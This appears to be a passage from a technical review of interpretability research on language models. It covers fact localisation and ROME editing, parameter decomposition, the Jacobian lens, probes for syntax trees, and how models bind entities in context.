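The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. To get k, the researchers average the neuron strengths at the subject's last token over several contexts. To get v, they search for a layer output that makes the model predict the new answer.

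Suppose there are two neurons, C and W are both the identity matrix, and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0). That key returns (1, 0), which stands for Seattle. To make it return (0, 1), which stands for Paris, the edit adds (−1, 1) times the first coordinate of the incoming key. A key of (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's key. But a key of (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4), so the edit also affects subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's.

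On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit to one matrix. This is stronger evidence that the edit works than that the matrix originally stored the fact, because ROME's formula can write a new pair into any matrix, whatever it did before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from this observation and applies ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

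### Edits also work where tracing finds little

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facts are easiest to edit at the layers where tracing locates them. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, the study compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. If facts were easiest to edit where tracing locates them, the two would be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero in most other layers. Tracing also placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit.

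The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because ROME achieved on average over 96% of the possible improvement in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But this similar success across layers also weakens the claim that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored, since an edit that works in almost any layer can't identify the original location.

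A simple explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that supply it, because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 units in the direction for Seattle. An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 units in the direction for Paris could change the answer even though layer 16 still adds the same 3 units for Seattle.

Hase and colleagues tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing predicted success best in a variant they call Fact Forcing, which copies the conditions of tracing in that the subject is noisy and the edit must restore the correct answer. Even in that variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose the layer.

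Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to find where activations carry information, but they object to using that finding to choose which weights to edit. Later researchers have continued to use it this way. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that ROME, MEMIT and two newer editors, AlphaEdit and PMET, assume that facts are stored in a particular way, and tests the assumption by tracing facts in a toy model. The study edited the first of the model's two feed-forward layers because it scored higher. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still list knowledge editing via localisation among the safety applications of interpretability, and Nanda's account of how a model recalls facts about Michael Jordan still places the lookup in the feed-forward layers.

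The lookup account may well be right about how information flows, but tracing and a successful edit aren't enough to show that particular weights store a fact. If they do, damaging those weights should remove the fact and leave unrelated facts intact, while damaging other weights should not remove it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Layers and matrices are units that engineers chose, and training has no obvious reason to give each one a separate job. In parameter decomposition, researchers look for better units in the weights themselves. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components,

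θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

each of which is a full set of weights, mostly close to zero. Training pushes the components to add up to the original network, to be simple, and to be few in number on any one input. To enforce the last condition, the method estimates from gradients which components matter for an input, runs the network with only those, and penalises any change in the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey followed in June 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition. It divides each matrix into rank-one pieces that each detect one direction in the input and write one direction to the output. A small extra network assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. Multiplying a piece of importance 0 by any number from 0 to 1 must therefore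 leave the output unchanged, however the other pieces are scaled within their own ranges. A penalty on the total importance keeps the number of necessary pieces small.

Both methods recovered the expected parts in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, such as one that stores five features in two dimensions. Late in 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs applied the stochastic version to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, far fewer than a commercial model. They reported finding parts for concepts such as golf and basketball.

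Training the components takes a lot of compute. A more fundamental problem is that the result depends on what the researcher counts as simple. A rank-one piece is a structural hypothesis about weights, much as a direction is one about activations, and the method would split a mechanism that needs several dimensions at once into several pieces. The importance scores also depend on the inputs, so a piece that matters only for rare texts can look useless. In a large model, nobody has a list of the true mechanisms to check the result against.

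The same fact looks different in each unit:

| Unit | A possible account of "Jordan plays basketball" | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Several neurons respond to the name, and each adds part of the answer | What the same neurons do for other names |
| Direction or subspace | The activation at "Jordan" has a large component along a basketball direction | Which weights put it there |
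| Layer or matrix | A middle feed-forward layer turns the name's key into the sport | Which part of the matrix does so |
| Weight component | A rank-one piece detects the name and writes the sport | Whether another decomposition would work as well |

These accounts can all be true. A neuron is a fixed part of the network, but a direction is defined only for a particular site, and a weight component only for a particular method of dividing the weights.

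### Content that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that a small part of what activations encode has a special role. The paper studies several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which many specialised processes in the brain share a small store of information that a person can report and reason with.

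The method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. For each layer, the researchers compute how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying this average by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to produce "spider" now or later.

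There are more of these directions than dimensions, so they may span the entire space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that are sums of positive amounts of only a few directions, usually at most 25. For example, if three words have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in two dimensions, and only one word is allowed at a time, the allowed point closest to an activation of (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5). The remainder is (0.5, −0.5). In the real models, the J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variance of activations in every layer.

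The most informative tests involve words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping its strength with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

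Another direction for "spider" might work as well as the one in the J-space. To test this, the researchers built vectors for the hidden concepts from average activations, without the J-lens, and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so in 28%, even though they held most of the variance. When the researchers exchanged the remainders but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that the remainders had worked mostly by feeding back into the J-space.

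Other tasks do not rely on the J-space. After a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in both cases, so this is a clear example of a representation that forms even when the model doesn't use it for the task.

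Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a band of layers, but kept the directions for words the model was about to produce. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, but sentiment classification barely changed.

The J-lens selects directions for their effect on output words, so the finding that they affect what the model reports is partly built into the method. This objection is weaker for the hidden steps, but those directions could contain some of the answer. For example, the one for "spider" might include a little of "8". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this possibility. Nanda reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for a working memory convincing.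 On some of his prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden concept. He regards the J-lens as a useful approximation but not a canonical one.

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and its output is a list of tokens ranked by score. If the list includes "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the model relates them. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 attempts gave the right new answer. Replacing countries worked best, and replacing number words worked poorly. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and it isn't clear whether the model or the lens is responsible.

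Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and coherently. They take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. Averaging over contexts helps explain this preference. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it even though the model uses it in every context.

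### Reading from one token

All these methods also require researchers to choose a token. Those who study whole sentences often choose the last token or the full stop, and there is some evidence that models gather information there. Nanda points to J-lens readings in which the full stop holds a summary of the sentence, for example that the sentence expresses grief.

In a decision task, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of past choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for the two sets of words reversed the choice. The full stop itself has no meaning that would explain these readings, so the model had apparently worked out a strategy there before choosing a letter.

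The Jordan example shows how probing only one position can miss information the model has recalled. The facts about the player first appear at the end of his name, but at a later token the model needs only the fact that completes the sentence. A probe for "Chicago" at the end of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" might fail even though the model had recalled the city a few tokens earlier.

An experiment with lists suggests how much earlier text is missing from the activations at a single token. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 80 unrelated words and applied the J-lens at each comma. Only about six of the words already listed were among the top 25 readings in any of the middle layers, and that number didn't grow as the list went on. When the 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words still to come. The activations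 at the comma seem to encode the category rather than a record of the list. A trained probe might recover more than the J-lens does, but copying the list forward would be mostly unnecessary, because attention can retrieve each word from its own position.

In another experiment, researchers added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", to the tokens of a user's message, then had the model say which thought it had detected. The concept strongly affected the output only later, in the reply, when the model named the thought. Switching off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, chosen because they copy J-space content between tokens, reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

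The wording of the prompt can also change what a model encodes at a given token. When a question before a passage asked for the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" appeared in the J-lens readings within the passage. When the question asked only for the next word, the label did not appear, although the model still produced an adjective. A researcher who probes plain sentences may therefore miss information that the model would encode at the same tokens after a different question.

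## Do language models represent syntax as trees?

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a language model has to match the verb to "keys", even though "cabinet" is nearer. Linguists explain this agreement with a dependency tree, a diagram that links every word except the root to another word, called its head. Each link has a type, such as subject or object. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. A transformer has only a vector for each token, so researchers looking for a tree have to make an assumption about how vectors could encode one.

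### Trees as distances between vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that the distances between word vectors, after a suitable transformation, match the distances between the words in the sentence's syntax tree. They called this the "structural hypothesis".

The distance between two words in a syntax tree depends on the convention for connecting them. Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies, which makes the adjective "rusty" the root of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". "Are" and "keys" attach to "rusty", "to" attaches to "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "to".

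| Pair | Distance in the sentence | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, are | 4 | 2 |
| cabinet, are | 1 | 4 |

Other conventions make "are" the root and attach "keys" directly to it, which gives tree distances of 1 and 3. "Keys" is the closer noun either way.

The structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that for any two words i and j in a sentence

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

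where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activations in one layer. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. For a new sentence, the researcher computes every pairwise distance and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason why it should. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree: "The", "to" and "rusty". Each is one link from "keys" and two links from the other neighbours. If ordinary distances had to match these numbers, "The" and "to" would lie on exactly opposite sides of "keys", and "rusty" would have to lie opposite both of them, which is impossible. With squared distances, each link can have its own axis, and steps along different axes add up by Pythagoras's theorem.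 Leaving out the two articles, one solution is:

| Word | Position after applying B | Squared distance from "are" |
|---|---|---|
| rusty | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| are | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| keys | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| cabinet | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |

Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix. Multiplying a word's vector by this matrix gives a vector whose squared length approximates the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

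They kept the probe simple so that it could not learn to parse by itself, though they expected a deep network to parse more accurately. They claimed specifically that a matrix exists that produces the required distances, not that syntax is encoded linearly in general. This differs from the claim that features are directions, because no direction in the structural probe stands for "subject" and a squared distance is not a linear function of the activations.

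They tested BERT and ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, on newspaper sentences. The score is the percentage of the correct tree's links that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and type.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained layer | 59.8% |
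| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most useful comparison is between ELMo's trained and untrained layers, because the probe is equally powerful on both. Training the language model adds 17 points. The probe also needed only a small part of the space. The activations of ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, but giving B more than 64 or 128 output dimensions brought no further improvement.

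### Could the probe be memorising words?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much various probes on ELMo could memorise. They did not test the structural probe, but their bilinear probe also uses a single matrix to compare pairs of words. For the control task on parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. For the control task on heads, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

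| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The more complex probes gained little or nothing on parts of speech and a few points on syntactic heads, but they were much better at learning random labels. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, mostly failed to make them more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked better on parts of speech, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The bilinear probe reached 82.4% on the control task, so a simple form doesn't prevent memorisation.

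*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) is one of two replies that question what selectivity measures. It points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which gives each known word its label and guesses the most common label for the rest. A lookup table isn't ideal for real grammar, because the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. So a probe that can memorise random labels may not have relied on memory for the real task.

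*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one, so it also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. This may explain why Hewitt and Liang found lower selectivity for ELMo's first layer than for its second (26.0 against 31.4), even though the first layer was more accurate on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%). Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when comparing probes on the same activations.

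### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe could also predict the tree from word meanings. Keys are often rusty, so a probe might link "keys" and "rusty" without using any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing many of the words in their test sentences with invented words that kept the right endings. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" might become "The brips to the glont are plisk", which has the same tree. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the ordinary and the altered ones.

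The structural probe did worse on nonsense. Its score here was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline was the most common tree for sentences of the same length. BERT beat this baseline by 0.078 on ordinary sentences but by only 0.037 on nonsense, so its lead shrank by 53%. The lead of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next. A second probe, which learned the same kind of matrix but was trained directly to predict the correct tree, got 15.4 percentage points fewer links right on nonsense, on average. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

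Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude from the drop that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful clue, so their scores may have dropped because they had learned to rely on it. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense, but there were too few suitable invented words. The experiment does show that a probe's score on ordinary text overstates how much of the tree it recovers from syntax alone.

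They add that trees without directions or types are easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and 36 types of link raises the number to just over one billion.

### Adding the type and direction of a link

The structural probe's distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because "chases" is one link from each noun in both. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tried to recover the missing information from the direction in which one word's vector lies from another's. Their polar probe is also a single matrix B, but it has two goals. Squared distances should match the tree, as before. In addition, the vectors B(hᵢ − hⱼ) for linked words should point the same way if the links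 have the same type and be at right angles if they don't. The second goal adds a penalty,

10 × average of (cos θ − s)²

where θ is the angle between the vectors for two links, and s is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. To classify a new link, the researchers compare its vector with the average vector for each type. If the vector points the opposite way from the best match, the other word is the head.

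In layer 16 of models such as BERT-large and Llama 2 7B, the polar probe's angles distinguished pairs of links of the same type from pairs of different types with an AUROC of 95%. The structural probe reached 74%, less than the 80% for the raw activations. The raw score probably reflects parts of speech, since nouns and verbs cluster separately. On a model with random weights, the polar probe stayed at chance (50%). When a link counted as correct only if both its head and type were right, the scores were 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. BERT may have an advantage because its vector for "keys" can depend on the later words "are" and "rusty", while the vectors in the other two models can't depend on later words.

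The polar probe can't meet both of its goals exactly. In "big rusty keys", both adjectives modify "keys". If the two links have the same direction and length, "big" and "rusty" are at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. A chain of two links of the same type gives a squared distance of 4 instead of 2. Even a model that parsed every sentence correctly could therefore fit this geometry only approximately.

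*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested both probes on sentences built to separate the possible causes of error. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, but heavily on the distance between linked words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels deep in natural sentences, the structural probe did about as well as the raw activations.

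Nonsense words do a lot of harm and unpredictable words do little, probably because an unpredictable word such as "trombone" still has a meaning and a familiar part of speech. An invented word offers little more than its ending and position.

Both probes also often linked the verb to the nearer noun by mistake in sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves". They made more errors when the two nouns had the same number, as here, than when one was singular and the other plural. This may be why the results looked better in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's earlier post explaining the original method. It showed that BERT-large kept a singular subject close to its verb as more and more plural nouns came between them, but all four of its sentences mixed singular and plural nouns. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" also mixes them, so it is not the hardest example for testing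 whether a model represents syntax as a tree.

Overall, the probing evidence supports an approximate version of the tree hypothesis. Probes can recover many of the short, shallow syntactic links between words from trained models, but not from untrained ones. The evidence is weakest for long and deeply nested links, where a tree would differ most from simply linking neighbouring words.

### Does the model use the tree?

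Probes can show that a tree is readable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews 2021 work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who erased features such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. Erasing features that a probe could read accurately did not always worsen the predictions much.

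In 2021, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy tested whether language models use the syntax tree itself. They changed a model's activations so that a syntactic probe would recover a different parse, then checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. They found evidence that some models based on BERT use a representation resembling tree distance. This is the most direct support for the structural probe's hypothesis, but it covers only some of the models they tested, all small by current standards.

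Most other interventions study agreement, because the right answer is a single word. In a typical experiment, the researcher patches the activation at "key" from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" and measures how far the model's preference moves from "are" to "is". A large shift shows that the activation supplies the number of the verb. It doesn't show that the model used a tree to find the subject, since a rule such as "agree with the first noun" would produce the same shift.

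That shortcut doesn't work for nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", which is neither the first noun nor the nearest. Millière reports that in a 2022 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, GPT-2 XL did worse than chance on the inner verb in sentences like this one. But in 2023, Andrew Lampinen tested a larger model, Chinchilla, after giving it a few example sentences, comparable to the practice that human participants had received. Chinchilla did better than the humans had. GPT-2 XL may therefore have failed partly because the task was unfamiliar.

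In 2021, Shauli Ravfogel, Grusha Prasad, Tal Linzen and Yoav Goldberg intervened on BERT's representation of relative clauses instead of grammatical number. They used iterative nullspace projection to find directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside it. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the relative clause is "that the man holds", so "are" must agree with "keys" rather than "man". Moving the activations along these directions changed BERT's verb predictions in the way expected from English grammar. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on others. BERT therefore appears to use the clause's boundary when predicting a verb. But a marker for "inside the clause" contains much less information than a full tree, and a model could combine several such markers without encoding the distance between each pair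 of words.

A 2022 study by Aaron Mueller, Yu Xia and Tal Linzen is harder to reconcile with a single tree. They changed the activations of individual neurons in models for several languages and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement. The models relied on one set of neurons when the subject stood next to the verb and on another when words came between them. In a tree, "keys" and "are" are equally close in "The keys are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", so a mechanism that used only tree distance would treat both sentences the same way. The models may combine a shortcut for neighbouring words with a more general mechanism. Attention heads may also do some of this processing, since Millière cites several studies in which individual heads link words in particular grammatical relations.

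### Questions, relative clauses and other gaps

In "I know what the boy broke", "what" is the object of "broke", even though it comes earlier. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "broke" the gap. In "I know that the boy broke", there is no filler, so an object such as "the vase" still has to follow. A model that tracks the filler should therefore assign a full stop a higher probability after the first example than after the second, and "the" a lower one.

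Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have gaps, and most linguistic theories treat them as one family. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald investigated whether language models also process them in a shared way. They compared sentences with a filler to matching sentences without one. They used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that learns which part of the activation to exchange, to find a part that controlled whether the model predicted a gap. They then used the part learned on one construction, such as questions, to intervene on another, such as relative clauses.

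The interventions transferred between constructions, and Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald conclude that the models arrive at similar abstract analyses of them. How well they transferred varied with the frequency of the construction, the type of filler and the surrounding context. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that linguists may need to give such factors more weight in their theories. The variation could also mean that the models have only a looser version of the linguists' category, learned partly from particular words and common patterns.

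The transfer results are good evidence that the models use something more general than a separate rule for each construction, but they provide little evidence about whether the models represent syntax as trees. To predict the full stop, a model needs to store that a filler has not yet been matched to a gap, and a single value could encode this. The evidence for a more general mechanism is also weaker when the expected next word is the same in both constructions, because a learned direction could then transfer just by making a full stop more likely.

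### Grammatical features shared across languages

For agreement, a model must represent that "keys" is plural as well as that it is the subject. The structural probe doesn't measure number. In 2025 Jannik Brinkmann, Chris Wendler, Christian Bartelt and Aaron Mueller used sparse autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, to look for features such as number, gender and tense. They found that many of these features had directions that were active across a wide range of languages. For instance, a direction for "plural" might be active for both "keys" and the Spanish "llaves".

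Removing only the shared directions reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical features to nearly chance in all the languages, so separate copies for each language can't have held much of the information. Changing the strength of the directions also altered grammatical features of the models' translations in a targeted way. Llama 3 8B learned mostly from English text, which makes the amount of sharing more surprising. The earlier neuron study by Mueller, Xia and Linzen found a similar overlap between languages for agreement, but only in models that predict the next word, not in models that fill in gaps, such as BERT.

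These results fit the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and they are compatible with syntax being represented as a tree. A direction can mark a word as plural, but "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" has two plural nouns. To identify which one is the subject, the model also needs some way of linking words.

### Syntax in negative values

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found another possible site for grammatical information in neurons' negative pre-activations, which researchers often ignore. A pre-activation is the number a neuron computes before applying its non-linear function. Most current models have replaced ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with smoother functions that let some through. GELU, for example, turns −0.5 into about −0.15 and −3 into almost zero, so later layers receive different values for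 the two.

The study focuses on "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations depart furthest from a bell curve. These neurons give very different values to similar inputs. For example, one in Pythia 1.4B separated the preposition "for" from the article "the". In eight of the ten word pairs it separated most strongly, both values were negative.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of the top 1% of these neurons in each layer to zero, leaving positive values unchanged. All three models became much worse at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs of nearly identical sentences. Doing the same to a random 1% of neurons had no such effect.

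A drop in grammar could be part of a general decline. To check this, the researchers applied the same change to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, and increased their number until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as it did with its Wasserstein neurons changed. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons, depending on the model, but left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, changing the ordinary neurons generally did more harm. In Llama, it raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for changing the much smaller number of Wasserstein neurons. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the Wasserstein neurons mattered more.

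Changing the neurons in the early layers did the most damage to subject–verb agreement and to sentences with omitted words. For filler-gap sentences, errors accumulated as the researchers extended the change to more layers. In Pythia, the same change did more harm at later stages of training, as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve.

The matched comparison makes a general breakdown an unlikely explanation. The neurons' role in syntax is less clear. In Llama, the extra errors fell on articles, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, but not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The neurons may therefore help the model identify the small grammatical words that parsing depends on, without taking part in the parsing itself. If a model confused "to" with "the" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", it would lose the clue that "cabinet" isn't the subject, even if its mechanism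 for linking subjects to verbs still worked.

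## Do language models represent the things a text describes?

A story mentions a chest containing only an old key, then continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although this is never stated. The chest is a semantic object, here meaning an entity or situation that is described in a text and whose properties can change as the text goes on. To track the chest, a model has to infer that it is empty, which takes more than keeping the words "chest", "key" and "pick up" available. A syntax tree doesn't contain this information, because it links the words within one sentence and doesn't represent how that sentence changes things mentioned earlier.

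### Reading the state of a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of object states in BART and T5. Both language models have an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. They trained the models further on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the coloured liquids in several beakers, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

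A linear probe then used the encoder's activations at the words for the object to classify statements about the current situation, such as "the chest is open", as true or false. In TextWorld a statement could also be unknown, for example if the player hadn't yet tried a key in a door. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe classified every statement correctly, either about one object or about the whole situation.

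| Text and unit | BART | T5 | Untrained network | Best simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy, one beaker | 75.0 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Alchemy, all beakers | 7.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| TextWorld, one object or pair | 95.2 | 96.9 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| TextWorld, whole situation | 48.7 | 53.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |

The baselines are two simple guesses, that nothing has changed since the start and that each object is in its most common final state. The trained models clearly beat both, but for single beakers the margin was only about 13 points. General training on ordinary text contributed more than the extra training on Alchemy and TextWorld. T5 still reached 74.1% on single beakers without the extra training.

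In Alchemy, the probe read a beaker's state best from the words that first described that beaker, especially the colour word. From the words for a different beaker, it did hardly better than always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, information about an object's state was much less concentrated in the words for that object, and reading the state from the mention of another object lowered the probe's score by only 1 to 3 points.

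To test whether models use these representations, Li and colleagues ran a model on two Alchemy texts that began identically. The first ended by draining the first beaker, and the second by draining the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second run into the first. If the model uses these activations, it should now treat both beakers as empty, although each text emptied only one. The share of generated instructions that made sense if both were empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% with T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% with BART.

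*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence for an approximate representation of the objects' states. That seems about right, because the copied activations might have marked the second beaker as "just drained" or "just mentioned" rather than as empty, and a model that avoids beakers marked this way would write similar instructions. Models trained on text alone also seem to track states less well than they could. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that models predicted both the states and the text of Alchemy significantly better when their training included the true states.

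The encoder's access to later words also limits what these results show about current models. In a model that reads only left to right, the activations at a beaker's first mention can't reflect a later instruction, so the updated state must be elsewhere.

### The binding problem

"Ann lives in Paris, Bo lives in Rome" and "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Paris" contain the same words but describe different situations. If a model encoded each text by adding up one direction for each person and city, both texts would have the same sum, Ann + Bo + Paris + Rome. A probe could find all four names in that sum but not who lives where. The model needs some way to bind each person to the right city. One older proposal, Paul Smolensky's tensor product, multiplies the person's vector by the city's vector instead of adding them.

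The weights can't store the answer in advance, because the pairs are new in every text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, therefore looked for it in the activations, mostly in LLaMA-30b. They proposed that models use binding IDs, abstract tags that work as follows:

1. The model assigns one tag to the first pair and another to the second, whatever the names and cities are.
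2. It adds the first tag to the activations at "Ann" and "Paris", and the second to those at "Bo" and "Rome".
3. When a question mentions Ann, it looks for the city with Ann's tag.

The activation at "Paris" is then the sum of two vectors, one for the city and one for the tag. In a two-dimensional version, let the first coordinate be 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, and the second be 1 for Ann's tag and −1 for Bo's. "Paris" is at (1, 1) and "Rome" at (−1, −1). Adding (0, −2) to "Paris" and (0, 2) to "Rome" moves them to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The cities stay the same, but Paris now has Bo's tag and Rome has Ann's, so a model that matches tags should answer that Ann lives in Rome.

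Feng and Steinhardt did this with real activations. Their texts said that each person lived in the capital of some country, and the model had to name the city. To find the difference between the tags, they averaged activations over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first country from the average at the second. This cancelled out the countries' own contributions. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model's answers then matched the original text, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

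| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

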